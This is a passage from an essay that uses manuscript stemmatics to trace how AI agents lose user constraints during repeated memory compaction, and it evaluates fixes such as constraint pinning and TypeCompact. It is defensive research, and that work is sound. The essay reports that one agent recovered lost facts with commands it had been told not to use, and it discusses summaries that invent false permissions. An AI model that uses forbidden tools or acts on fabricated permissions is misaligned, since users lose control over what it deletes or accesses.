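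If only reports D and E lack the constraint, a single loss on the branch from A to B would explain both omissions. B could also have kept the constraint, and the two reports could have dropped it separately, but the single loss is more parsimonious because it requires fewer changes.

That preference can be checked with a little arithmetic. Let *q* be the chance of losing the constraint on any one branch, and assume that losses are permanent. A loss on the way to B has probability *q*, after which D and E are bound to lack the constraint. Two separate losses require B to keep it and both reports to drop it, which has probability (1 − *q*)*q*². The single loss is therefore more likely by

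*q* / ((1 − *q*)*q*²) = 1 / (*q*(1 − *q*))

to one. With a loss rate of 20%, close to the 19% that Salle and colleagues found in real coding sessions, this comes to about six to one. It is never less than four to one, whatever the loss rate.

The result fails if reports drop constraints much more often than memories do. This is quite possible, since a report usually describes findings and need not repeat the rules. If B had a 5% chance of losing the constraint and each report a 50% chance, two separate losses would be almost five times as likely as one loss at B. An investigator who can get the memory a helper was working from should score that memory instead of the helper's report.

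Now suppose that F lacks the constraint too, and only G has it. These are the simplest histories:

| What happened | Losses | Recoveries | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B lost it, and F lost it separately | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A lost it, and G got it back | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D, E and F each lost it separately | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Counting changes can't distinguish between the first two histories, even though the first summary was sound in one and caused the whole problem in the other. If a lost constraint can't be recovered, the second history is ruled out and two separate losses are the simplest explanation.

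Recovery only has to be rarer than loss, not impossible, to break the tie. If each branch has a 20% chance of losing the constraint and a 2% chance of regaining it, the history with two losses is about five times as likely as the one with a recovery. The 2% is invented. If recovery were as likely as loss, the two histories would again be equally likely.

The log may settle the matter if it shows that C was G's only source and A was C's. In that case, G can't have recovered a specific detail such as "until 30 June". A general rule such as "ask before deleting" is weaker evidence, because a model might write it unprompted. If the text of A turns up, reading it will also settle the matter.

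### How checking errors mislead the search

So far every check has been correct. If each one has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong result over 28 snapshots is

1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.76, or 76%.

A 5% error rate is realistic and possibly optimistic. Salle and colleagues' judge disagreed with a person on 6.4% of its labels, a rate that would raise the 76% to 84%. Wang and colleagues' main judge scored perfectly, but on only 50 examples, so its true error rate could still be about 6%. Their second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, disagreed with a person on two of the 50.

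Chen's three judges did worse. Pairs of them agreed on 62% to 83% of the summaries, though these figures include the judge that labelled every rule as dropped. If two judges agree 83% of the time and make independent mistakes equally often, each is wrong about 9% of the time. At that rate, a run of 28 checks would have a 94% chance of containing at least one error. Scoring parts instead of whole rules would probably raise the risk.

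Halving needs fewer checks, so errors are less likely. With five checks, the risk of at least one error is 23%. But each error does more damage. Suppose the constraint was lost at the 19th compaction, and the first check wrongly finds it missing from snapshot 14. The search then skips every later snapshot. It finds the constraint in snapshots 7, 10, 12 and 13, and wrongly identifies the 14th compaction as the point of loss.

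A full scan tolerates errors better. If the loss is permanent, the results should be a run of "present" followed by a run of "missing", and the investigator can choose the step that leaves the fewest results out of place. A stray "missing" at snapshot 6 then does not change the answer. Errors right beside the true step can still shift it, but usually by only a step or two.

The table compares three approaches at a 5% error rate, assuming independent errors and a loss well away from either end of the line:

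| Method | Checks | Chance of naming the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Halving, one check per snapshot | 5 | 77% |
| Every snapshot once, then the best-fitting step | 28 | about 81% |
| Halving, majority of three checks per snapshot | 15 | 96% |

Repeating a few checks therefore works better than making many different ones, but the repeats need to be independent. A judge that misreads a sentence once will probably misread it again, so the three checks should come from different models or include a person. A quicker precaution is to recheck the two snapshots on either side of the answer. In the example, a second look at snapshot 14 would probably expose the mistake.

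A judge's errors can also be biased in one direction. The judge that Salle and colleagues used mostly erred by marking missing rules as present. A judge with this bias will sometimes miss a loss in the summary where it occurs and detect it only in the next one, dating the loss too late.

A summary's wording can lead to that mistake. In a trial run from *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026), a summary included the line "Maintained all 10 DECAY-FACTS", referring to ten facts the agent was supposed to remember, but none of the facts themselves. A careless judge might have marked all ten as present. Requiring the judge to quote the words that express each part would prevent this.

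### Contamination

Textual critics call it contamination when a scribe draws on more than one manuscript, for instance by copying one and correcting the copy against another. Paul Maas's method assumes that each scribe followed a single manuscript, and he wrote that nobody had yet found a remedy for contamination.

He was pessimistic because contamination undermines both kinds of evidence the method relies on. A scribe can copy an error from a second manuscript, so a shared error no longer proves that two copies have a common ancestor. A scribe can also use the second manuscript to fill a gap that nobody could have filled by guessing. The repaired copy then looks as if it can't descend from the manuscript with the gap, although it does. A good repair leaves no trace, so the editor may have no reason to suspect one.

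Mixing of sources sometimes leaves traces in a manuscript. The manuscript may have corrections between the lines or alternative readings in the margin, which a later scribe could have copied into the text. It may follow one family for the first half of a work and another for the second, which suggests that the scribe changed exemplars. It may also combine two competing readings in one sentence. If there are no such traces, an editor looks for a copy that shares distinctive errors with two otherwise separate families.

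Jurczak lists contamination among the limits of existing computer programs. His own method always produces a tree, so contamination shows up only as families that fail to appear. Contamination might explain why the manuscript L5 disrupts its family in the life of Saint Donatus, but coincidental errors could have the same effect.

In an agent's memory, contamination is common and often useful. It happens when:

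- a user repeats the rule, as the script did in one version of the inbox experiment;
- the agent rereads a file or searches an archive that still contains the rule;
- the agent merges reports from several helpers.

The second source can also introduce mistakes. *Wait...what was I doing?* describes a coding agent that looked up a fragment of its earlier history and concluded from it that something had "never actually been verified", although it had been. Another agent said a detail came from its summary when the summary didn't contain it. An agent's account of where it learned something is poor evidence, so the investigator should look for the source in the log.

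The log is the main advantage agents have over manuscripts. A medieval scribe seldom noted that he had consulted a second copy, whereas an agent's log can contain the user's message, the file the agent opened and the reports it merged. When the log has these records, they reveal contamination, but all three procedures above still fail when contamination occurs.

#### In a single line

Saha's main experiment shows how contamination affects repeated halving. Saha gave an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, a file of ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline and a code for a build freeze. Saha's program deleted the file immediately afterwards. The agent then worked through a long audit that forced it to compact its memory 108 times.

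All ten facts were missing from the first summary and stayed missing until one of the agent's own searches happened to bring them back. Summaries 30 and 31 contained all ten, but none appeared from summary 32 onwards.

An investigator who searched this run by halving would check summaries 54, 27, 13, 6, 3 and 1, find the facts missing each time, and blame the first compaction. The facts were lost there, but the agent had them again just before the 32nd compaction, which lost them again. If the agent had made a mistake after summary 40 because it lacked one of these facts, the 32nd compaction would be the more relevant failure. Halving always finds a real loss if the checks are correct, but when there are several losses, which one it finds depends on where the midpoints fall.

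The investigator can fix this by dividing the line wherever the log shows that the constraint came back, then searching each stretch separately. Starting from summary 30, repeated halving would find the 32nd compaction in six checks. Finding the dividing points may take more work than the search itself, because the constraint can return in the middle of a long search result that nobody thought important. The investigator can start by looking for the constraint's distinctive words in everything the agent read between compactions.

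In Saha's second run, the software reinserted the facts into the agent's context after every compaction. The first three summaries lacked them, 53 of the next 63 contained them, and the last 72 lacked them. Each compaction could keep or lose the facts regardless of what the previous one did, so a binary search couldn't reliably find every loss, and all 138 summaries would have to be checked. Saha doesn't fully explain why the summaries stopped including the facts.

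The agent in that run had the facts throughout because the software kept supplying them. An investigator has to score everything an agent received to explain what it did, but only the summary to judge the summariser.

A final report can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a loss from memory. The agent in the first run reported all ten facts, although its last summary contained none of them. It had searched the session files saved on the disk, using commands it had been told not to use.

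These are two runs of one small model, and the ten facts were not constraints. Saha counted only exact matches, so a paraphrase would have looked like a loss. Every summary also contained either all ten facts or none, whereas the parts of a constraint can change one at a time. Still, the runs show that a lost item can return and disappear again.

#### In a branching memory

Contamination can hide an early loss. Suppose B loses the constraint, but the agent writing E also reads a report from C's side of the tree and recovers it from there. Of D and E, only D then lacks the constraint, so parsimony wrongly places a single loss between B and D.

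If the log includes the extra report, E has two parents, and the record of descent is a network rather than a tree. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces such networks in the opposite direction, from a corrected fact to the stored conclusions that now need to change. In one of its examples, a conclusion requires only one of two facts to be true, so correcting one to false doesn't affect it if the other is still true. Similarly, a merged memory can keep a constraint that only one of its parents still had, and the loss in the other parent then doesn't show in the merged memory or its descendants.

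Their main finding is that an incomplete record can be good enough for repairs. They gave a supply-chain assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, and had it store conclusions that built on one another. A model noted which earlier memories supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, following these notes from a corrected fact reached only about half of the memories derived from it, but 95% to 100% of those that had become wrong. A random network with the same number of links reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

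An incomplete record of this kind probably wouldn't help to find a lost constraint. The model recorded what supported a conclusion, but a memory that has lost a constraint has no statement of it to support, so the record could easily omit the link to the parent that should have supplied it. To trace lost constraints, the software should record every source, whether or not the new memory seems to use it.

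#### In a noisy set of scores

Contamination also removes the easiest way to spot checking errors. When losses are permanent, an isolated "present" in a long run of "missing" must be a mistake, so it can be ignored when choosing the best-fitting step. But in Saha's first run, two summaries contained the facts and 106 didn't. A judge that wrongly found the facts in 5% of those 106 would produce about five false positives, and the two correct results would look like errors too.

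Two clues can separate a real recovery from a false positive by the judge. A real recovery has a source, so the log should contain the constraint shortly before the summary in question. It also tends to bring back specific wording. The return of "until 30 June" after ten summaries without it is unlikely to be a false positive, but a vague remark about being careful with deletions could easily be one.

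### An experiment on a known tree

No known study has tested stemmatic methods on an agent's memory. The nearest work applies them to the models themselves. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested whether one language model derives from another by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. It used questions to which the first model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gives. These answers are close equivalents of conjunctive errors. In one comparison using 40 such questions, a related model gave the same answer to 39 and an unrelated model to 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so choosing questions this way made descent much easier to detect. *LLM DNA* (2025) used neighbour joining to build a family tree of models, and its order broadly matched their real history. Neither study examined text that a model had summarised.

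The missing experiment would resemble Heinrichi, the artificial tradition with a known copying history. Researchers could write 50 constraints, each with all six parts, and put each into a long history. An agent would compact each history into one memory, then write two new memories from that one, four from those two, and eight from those four. The software would save all 15 memories in each tree and record the source of each.

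Two people who didn't know the shape of the tree would then score each part in each memory. Their scores would show where every change happened. The researchers would then hide everything except the original instruction, the tree and its eight final memories, and use each method to identify the branch on which each part changed. The methods should include parsimony with and without recovery, a calculation based on measured loss rates, and a language model that simply reads the texts.

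The comparison should also include the crude rule of always attributing a loss to the first compaction. This rule could be hard to beat. In the five-round test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, it would have been right for roughly half of the losses. In both of Saha's runs, all ten facts were missing from the first summary.

Half of the trees should contain contamination, where a user repeats the constraint on one branch or an agent merges two memories. The researchers could run each method on these trees twice, once with the extra source in the log and once without, to measure how much recording that source helps. They could also replace the human scores with a model's scores to see how quickly accuracy falls as scoring errors increase.

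About 200 changes would be enough to measure each method's accuracy to within seven percentage points. If the best method barely beat the crude rule, parsimony would be of little use to an investigator who has only the final memories, and it would be sensible to save the intermediate ones. If the best method did much better, the next step would be to test whether it still works when the tree is also unknown.

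## Recovering the original instruction from later summaries

If nobody kept the user's first message, an investigator may have to reconstruct its wording from the surviving summaries. Manuscript editors often do the same with copies of a lost original. They use the stemma, a family tree of the copies, to choose between the surviving readings, and where every copy is wrong they have to guess.

### Choosing between readings

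When manuscripts disagree, an editor counts the independent branches that support each reading rather than the individual copies. Paolo Chiesa illustrates this in Roelli's handbook with an invented tree in which manuscript A forms one branch, while B, C and D all descend from a single lost manuscript. If B, C and D agree against A, the count is one to one, because the three only repeat what their ancestor contained. A clear majority requires at least three independent branches.

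Marina Buzzoni gives an example from the *Lai de l'ombre*, the poem that Bédier edited. At line 217, the seven manuscripts have four versions of one phrase. In the three-branched stemma that Gaston Paris proposed in 1890, only the version in manuscripts D and E occurs in two branches, so it is the best candidate for the original. This argument depends on Paris's stemma, which Bédier later gave up.

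Two-branched trees often produce ties between readings. The editor then asks which reading would more easily have turned into the other. In Cædmon's *Hymn*, a short Old English poem, God creates the world "for the children of men" in some manuscripts and "for the children of earth" in others. Many modern editors prefer "men", which matches Bede's Latin version. In 1946, Charles Wrenn argued for "earth" as the harder reading, because "children of men" was a familiar Christian formula.

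Sometimes two readings are each partly right. In a song by the troubadour Peire Vidal, one manuscript has *tornari* and another has *tornara*. Neither is a correct form, but combining them gives *tornarai*, "I shall turn".

The same steps work on the four summaries of the rule about client emails. B adds nothing to A, and C adds nothing to D, which leaves one summary from each branch:

```
A: Avoid deleting client emails without approval until 30 June.
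D: Never delete emails without written sign-off until 30 June.
```

| Part | A | D | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | until 30 June | until 30 June | until 30 June | The branches agree |
| Form of approval | any | written | written | Summarisers probably drop details more often than they invent them |
| Emails covered | clients' | all | clients' | The same |
| Force | avoid | never | never | Uncertain, but the stricter word is the safer guess |
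| Term | approval | sign-off | either | The meaning is the same |

The result is "Never delete client emails without written approval until 30 June". This is closer to the user's rule than either summary, and lacks only the word "my". But if A's summariser had added "client", keeping that word would leave all other emails unprotected. An agent that can still reach the user should ask, and protect all emails until it gets an answer.

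Both branches lost "my", so restoring it requires conjecture. Here the guess is easy, because the person who set the rule is probably the one whose approval counts. Editors treat conjecture as a last resort. In the manuscripts of the Old English poem *Battle of Brunanburh*, a battlefield "resounded" with the blood of warriors. Alistair Campbell changed the verb to "was darkened" in his 1938 edition because that seemed to fit better. Buzzoni thinks he was overconfident, since the manuscripts' image works as poetry.

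If no guess is good enough, the editor marks the passage with a dagger (†). A summariser could similarly write "the user set a condition on deletions, details lost", which would at least prompt the agent to ask the user.

### When only one copy survives

*Beowulf* survives in a single manuscript, so editors can't compare copies, but they can still find some mistakes. At line 2298 the manuscript has *hilde*, "battle", where the metre requires a word that alliterates with *westenne*, "wilderness". Many editors therefore print *wiges*, which has the same meaning as *hilde* and does alliterate.

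An instruction to an agent has no metre that would show where words are missing. An investigator might notice a contradiction in a summary, such as "delete, then ask the user to confirm", but a missing constraint usually can't be detected from the summary alone.

An agent with one line of summaries is in the same position, even if the software saved every snapshot. A later snapshot can't correct an earlier one unless the constraint was reintroduced from outside the summaries. Twenty-eight snapshots therefore count as one witness, the first. If that snapshot already lacked the constraint, the only way to recover it is conjecture. A model might guess that the user wanted to approve deletions, but it couldn't guess a $100 purchase limit or a date of 30 June.

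### Three summaries instead of one

Unlike an editor, a system designer can create more witnesses. The software could have three summarisers work separately from the same history and then compare their summaries. All three would need to read the history itself, because three summaries of an earlier summary would share its gaps.

Suppose each summary has a 53% chance of keeping a given constraint, the rate that Zerhoudi and colleagues found after one round of compaction. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one of the three keeps it is

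1 − 0.47³ ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

The chance that a majority keeps it is much lower:

3 × 0.53² × 0.47 + 0.53³ ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

A majority vote is therefore hardly better than a single summary, and even nine summaries would raise the figure only to 57%. Voting works for manuscripts because scribes get nearly every word right. If each of three scribes has a 99% chance of keeping a word, a majority will keep it 99.97% of the time. When each copy is more likely to lose something than to keep it, voting makes matters worse:

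| Chance that one summary keeps the constraint | At least one of three | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (ConPACT average) | 43% | 8% |
| 53% | 90% | 54% |
| 81% (SWE-chat) | 99% | 91% |

These figures favour keeping a constraint if any of the summaries contains it.

### Preferring the longer text

Keeping every constraint that appears anywhere means always preferring the longer text. Textual critics long followed the opposite rule. The University of Helsinki's *Lectio brevior, lectio potior* traces it to Johann Albrecht Bengel, who wrote in 1734 that the shorter reading is often, if not always, the authentic one. The reasoning was that scribes tended to copy explanatory notes into the text. Royse's finding that scribes omitted more than they added undermines the rule.

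Moisés Silva and Dirk Jongkind, who defend the preference for shorter readings, replied that Griesbach had already made an exception for short omissions, which make up most of Royse's evidence. Wilson answered that at least 81% of the omissions in Silva's study were single words, so the exception would cover most cases. That seems right, and *Breaking the Rules* (2019) goes further, arguing that the preference should play no part in New Testament criticism and in practice no longer does. The preference may have lasted so long because it was convenient. Royse observes, in a passage quoted in *Lectio Brevior as Mental Shortcut* (2013), that anyone can see which of two readings is shorter, whereas judging style or theology means weighing a great deal of evidence.

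Always preferring the longer text would also cause many errors. In Wilson's sample of singular readings, where the lone manuscript is probably wrong, it would give the wrong answer in 39% of cases. It does better for longer passages, as these percentages, calculated from his counts, show:

| Words added or omitted | Additions | Omissions | Longer text probably right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 769 | 1,143 | 60% |
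| 2 | 167 | 246 | 60% |
| 3–7 | 122 | 230 | 65% |
| 8 or more | 30 | 93 | 76% |

The percentages for omission may be too high, because an addition that later scribes copied is no longer singular and drops out of the count. Summarisers probably favour omission even more than scribes do, since they are meant to shorten text.

### Summaries that fail together

The 90% chance depends on the three summaries losing constraints independently. Independence is unlikely, because all the methods Wang and colleagues tested were weakest on the same kind of constraint.

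Wilson similarly complains that modern editions of the Greek New Testament tend to follow small groups of related manuscripts that all tend to omit words. Agreement within such a group is weak evidence that the shorter text is original.

The next table shows how much shared weaknesses could matter. In every row, a single summary keeps 53% of constraints on average:

| How retention varies between constraints | At least one of three | Majority of three |
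|---|---|---|
| All have a 53% chance | 90% | 54% |
| Half have a 72% chance, half 34% | 85% | 54% |
| Half have a 90% chance, half 16% | 70% | 52% |
| Every summary loses the same ones | 53% | 53% |

The second row uses the hardy and fragile rules that fitted the five-round test by Zerhoudi and colleagues. In the third row, a fragile constraint has only a 41% chance of appearing in at least one of the three summaries. Prohibitions are probably fragile, as they were in the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined.

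Using models from different companies might seem to solve this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the idea on a different task, in which pairs of models judged whether statements were true. They give the chance that both models make the same error as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of the false statements, and with another way of reading the verdicts they rose slightly.

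Putting the same correlations into the formula for two summaries that each lose 47% of constraints gives these results:

| Correlation | Both summaries lose the constraint |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 22% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 29% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 31% |

Changing model families would preserve only two or three more constraints in a hundred. This estimate uses correlations from another task, so the correlation between summarisers could be quite different. More capable models won't necessarily fail more independently, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were especially likely to agree when both were wrong.

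Even the correlation for each pair may not show how often all the summaries fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate that a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted. This rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests measuring joint failures directly. The ConPACT data should already allow this, because most of the methods shortened the same histories, and someone could count how often all of those methods lost the same constraint.

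*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how far voting can fall short when models get the same questions wrong. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but identifying that model required knowing the answer. Choosing is less of a problem with constraints, because an agent can usually follow several at once.

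### What it costs to keep everything

Keeping every constraint that appears in any memory also keeps the ones added by mistake. The best available estimate of how often such mistakes occur is the 17.8% rate of authority upgrades that Zhan and colleagues measured. If three memories made this error independently, at least one would contain it 44% of the time, but a majority would contain it only 8% of the time. Voting is therefore good at removing false additions, although it is poor at preserving real constraints.

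If a summary adds a false restriction, the agent will mostly ask the user some unnecessary questions, but a false permission, such as a note that the user approved deleting forty newsletters, could lead it to delete them. Restrictions and permissions should therefore have different rules. The software could keep a restriction if any of the three summaries contains it, but accept a permission only if all three do.

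If the memories' errors were independent, requiring all three to contain a permission would let a false one through about 0.6% of the time. It would also reject most genuine permissions. If each memory kept 61.5% of them, the rate at which users' own claims survived in the same tests, all three would contain a genuine permission only 23% of the time. The agent would have to ask again the other 77% of the time, which may be too often for a user who wants to leave it running overnight.

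Summaries can also preserve constraints that the user has since lifted. If a user first says "delete nothing" and later "go ahead", a summary that missed the second message would keep the ban. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that once earlier facts had reversed, memory stores that only added entries performed worse than no memory at all, while removing the contradicted entries maintained accuracy. A combined list of constraints therefore needs dates, so that a later instruction can replace an earlier one.

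### The middle of six copies

Another way to combine parallel copies is to find the middle of their meanings. *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models* (Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo, 2025) tests whether this middle is close to the original.

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 news items from randomly assembled headlines, each with an actor, an action, an object, a method, a reason, a place and a time. The researchers then altered the items in three ways:

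- **Omission.** They made six copies of each item and deleted one random sentence from each copy.
- **Paraphrase.** Six models rewrote each item, using 20 different prompts.
- **Slant.** Three of the models rewrote each item from a negative point of view and the other three from a positive one.

Another model, Jina-v3, converted every text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers took the mean and the median of the copies' vectors and measured how similar each was to the original's vector. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

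| Compared with the original | Omission | Paraphrase | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the copies | 0.9988 | 0.9609 | 0.9801 |
| Mean of the copies | 0.9977 | 0.9601 | 0.9763 |
| Llama 3 | – | 0.9540 | 0.9447 |
| Gemma 3 | – | 0.9290 | 0.9291 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.8987 | 0.9627 |
| Phi-4 mini | – | 0.8946 | 0.9807 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.8467 | 0.9382 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 0.8454 | 0.8699 |

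The median came closer to the original than the mean in all three tests, although the difference for paraphrases could easily be chance. It also came closer than almost every individual model. Surprisingly, the slanted versions were usually closer to the original than the neutral paraphrases. Opposite slants may partly cancel out in the median, but that can't explain why four of the six models also scored clearly higher on the slanted versions individually. The paraphrasing prompts may have asked for more rewriting.

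Aguilar-Canto and colleagues conclude that after heavy rewriting, the copy that has drifted least may be a better guide than the median. They connect this with Bédier's practice of editing from one good manuscript. Their results only weakly support the conclusion. In the slant test, Phi-4 mini beat the median by 0.0006, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the paraphrase test, no model beat the median on average, and the exception they describe is a single text. The best model was also different in each test, Llama 3 for paraphrase and Phi-4 mini for slant, so an investigator without the original wouldn't know which copy to trust.

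The results in ConPACT better support relying on one good copy. In the tool-use setting, GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt kept 88.4% of constraints on its own. Pooling the summaries from Gemma-4-E4B and the two versions of gpt-oss-120b would retain about 55% if their losses were independent, and at most 67% if no two kept the same constraint.

A good copy can still have gaps. The best manuscript of *Konungs skuggsjá*, a thirteenth-century Norwegian work, has lost 18 of its 86 leaves, and its editor filled the gaps from younger Icelandic copies. A system could likewise start with the summary from its most reliable summariser and add any constraints found only in the other summaries.

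Similar vectors are not evidence that a particular constraint survived, because each vector represents a whole text. Imagine a summary of 40 sentences that contribute equally to its vector, each pointing in a direction of its own. Deleting one sentence would leave a similarity of

√(39/40) ≈ 0.987.

That is higher than the score of any paraphrase in the experiment, even if the deleted sentence was "Delete nothing until I confirm". A copy that lost the prohibition could therefore score higher than one that kept it but was reworded throughout. Real sentences about the same task overlap in meaning, so losing one would probably change the similarity even less.

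Taking the median adds a further risk because it works rather like a majority vote. If only one of six summaries contained the prohibition, the median would probably be close to the five that didn't. The median is also a list of numbers, so an agent couldn't follow it as an instruction.

A summary can keep the right facts but lose the connections between them. *KEEP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well shortened texts preserve evidence, includes an example with two separate series and an answer about each. Several of the sixteen shortening methods kept both answers but no longer distinguished the series, and only one method preserved all four important statements. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A summary of an agent's instructions could fail in the same way by keeping "delete" and "ask first" but attaching "ask first"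 to sending emails instead of deleting.

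## Keeping the original and checking each copy

Editors reconstruct texts because the author's copy is gone, but a program can easily save a user's instruction to an agent word for word. If the software shows the agent the saved instruction after every compaction, nobody has to work out from four faulty summaries whether the user wrote "approval" or "sign-off". This is the strongest objection to using a stemma on agent memory, and it is right for most constraints.

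OpenClaw already keeps the full conversation on disk, but the model no longer sees it there. Besides saving the text, the software has to identify which sentences are constraints, return them to the agent's context, and check that later copies still agree with them. Professional scribes faced similar problems.

### How copying institutions guarded a text

The Masoretes were Jewish scribes and scholars who worked from about the end of the fifth century to the tenth, mainly in Tiberias and Mesopotamia. They protected the Hebrew Bible partly by counting its verses, words and letters. In the current version, the five books of the Torah have 5,845 verses, 79,980 words and 304,805 letters. Anyone who got a different total for a new copy knew it contained an error.

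A word or letter count doesn't show where an error is, and it misses changes that keep the length the same. "Delete nothing until I confirm" and "Delete nothing after I confirm" both have five words and 26 letters, but the second allows deletion before confirmation, which the first forbids.

Marginal notes recording how often an unusual form occurs helped copyists catch some of these changes. One old collection of such notes opens with a list of words that occur only twice in the Bible, once with the Hebrew prefix for "and" and once without. The collection is called *Oklah we-Oklah*, after the first pair on the list. A copyist about to replace a rare form with a common one would find a note confirming the rare one, so the notes protected the readings most at risk of trivialisation.

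The system preserved the consonants very well. Yemenite Torah scrolls, which scribes copied for centuries far from Europe, differ from European ones in only nine letters. The marks for vowels and chanting were less accurate, at least in print. The Israeli scholar Menachem Cohen spent over thirty years on the text and corrected about 1,500 errors of grammar and accentuation.

Counting letters can't correct errors made before the count. The Talmud puts the middle letter of the Torah nearly 5,000 letters away from the middle of today's text, so either someone miscounted or the text was different then. The Dead Sea Scrolls and the ancient Greek translation often differ from the Masoretic version.

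From the thirteenth century, universities such as Bologna and Paris tried to protect the exemplar instead. A bookseller called a stationer kept an approved copy of each textbook in unbound sections, or *peciae*, usually of four leaves. Scribes and students rented one section at a time, so several people could copy the same book at once. University officials inspected the exemplars and could fine a stationer for a faulty one.

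This *pecia* system kept the chain of copies short. A five-word constraint with a 78% chance of surviving five copyings in a row would have a 95% chance of surviving one. But any error the inspectors missed went into every copy. Modern editors of Thomas Aquinas have found serious faults in exemplars that Paris stationers hired out. Sections also wore out, and their replacements could introduce new errors, so one student's book could mix sections of different quality.

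A corrector compared a finished copy with its exemplar, or with another manuscript, and wrote changes between the lines or in the margin. The carelessly copied papyrus P66 has more than 400 corrections, and Codex Sinaiticus, a fourth-century Greek Bible, averages about thirty a page. Correctors evidently found many errors, but we can't tell from these counts how many they missed. A note in Sinaiticus records that someone checked part of it against a different, older manuscript, which is a good way to fix errors but can easily cause contamination. A correction only helps if the next scribe uses it, and the two scribes who copied Codex Claromontanus did not always use the corrections in its margins.

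### Putting the rule back after every compaction

The closest agent equivalent of the university exemplar is *constraint pinning*, which Chen tested. The software copies each rule into a store that compaction does not alter. After every compaction, it restores the rules word for word from that store, however many summaries came before, and checks that the shortened memory still implies them.

In the main test, compaction alone led agents to break a rule in 30% of sessions. With the rule pinned, they broke it in none of 189 sessions. A larger run with five of the seven models also had no violations, which puts the true rate below about 1.4%. The pinned rule took up roughly 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

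Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Chen also gave three models requests that resembled forbidden ones but were allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something below the spending limit. With a pinned rule, the agents carried out 99% of these requests, compared with 90% when the rule appeared in the full history. Pinning also prevented every violation when the relevant rule was mixed in with 15 irrelevant ones.

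A prompt that marked incoming content as untrusted did not reduce violations. Across five company rules, agents broke the rule in 43% of sessions with this prompt and in 40% with no protection. The prompt can't restore a rule that the summary has dropped.

It also matters where the rule stood in the first place. Chen delivered the same rules through four channels and measured how much compaction raised the violation rate:

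| Where the rule stood | Rise in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 |
| Tool output | 33 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| User's message | 50 |

A system message contains the operator's standing instructions, and the software in this test did not compact it. That exemption probably explains the advantage, rather than anything special about system messages. UK AISI's framework also exempts the user's input messages, so a rule in one of those should be about as safe. Most users can't edit the system message, but the software could copy their constraints into it.

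All of this assumes someone has already identified the rule. Pinning needs a rule the software can quote, and Chen leaves implicit rules out of scope.

### Finding constraints as they arrive

Wang and colleagues built a program that looks for constraints automatically. After each user message, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) reads that message, the agent's previous reply, and the list of constraints found so far. The reply helps the model interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the list helps it avoid duplicates. The researchers prompt the model to consider whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The model adds the instruction to the list only if it clearly would still apply, writing it as one sentence with a short quotation as evidence. The program attaches the list to the end of every summary.

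These are the results in percent, averaged over six methods of shortening histories of 100,000 tokens:

| Setting | Retention, summary | Retention, list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Web research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

The compliance test offered two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the summaries alone did little better. With the list, compliance came close to the 94% to 98% that the model reached when the researchers added the constraint themselves. The extra work took under 13 seconds even for the slowest chat history.

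The list was least complete for constraints that limit actions, such as waiting for approval before sending a message. In chat, it contained 82.7% of these constraints, which matter most when an agent can delete things.

Ordinary users may see more misses than this, because each constraint in the standard version of the test opened with "For the rest of this session", which makes it obvious that the instruction should persist. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" has no such opening. The figures also don't count any false constraints the program may have added.

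The list is also weak because it stores the model's one-sentence rewording, which is already a copy. The yes-or-no judge could have accepted a version that weakened the user's instruction. Attaching the user's exact words would avoid this, and the program already extracts a quotation.

### Sorting the memory before shortening it

Zerhoudi and colleagues built TypeCompact, which uses a classifier to label each item in memory as a constraint, procedure, belief, preference or past event before shortening anything. It then copies constraints and procedures unchanged, shortens beliefs and preferences, and can reduce past events to placeholders.

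A second program then acts as the corrector. It searches the new memory for each constraint's canonical form (its negation and object) and restores the original sentence if that form is missing. If the sentence no longer fits, the program marks the whole memory as unsafe.

This method kept 96% of safety rules over five rounds, while ordinary summaries kept 10%. The check mattered most where rules and procedures made up over 40% of the text. There, TypeCompact marked 28% of the memories as unsafe and kept every rule in the others. Without the check, the same memories seemed complete but had lost an average of 57% of their rules.

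The 96% flatters the method, because the researchers counted only rules that their classifier had labelled as constraints. A rule with the wrong label never entered the count. The classifier they recommend recognised about 93% of rules in their tests, so the share of all rules that survives is probably closer to

0.93 × 0.96 ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

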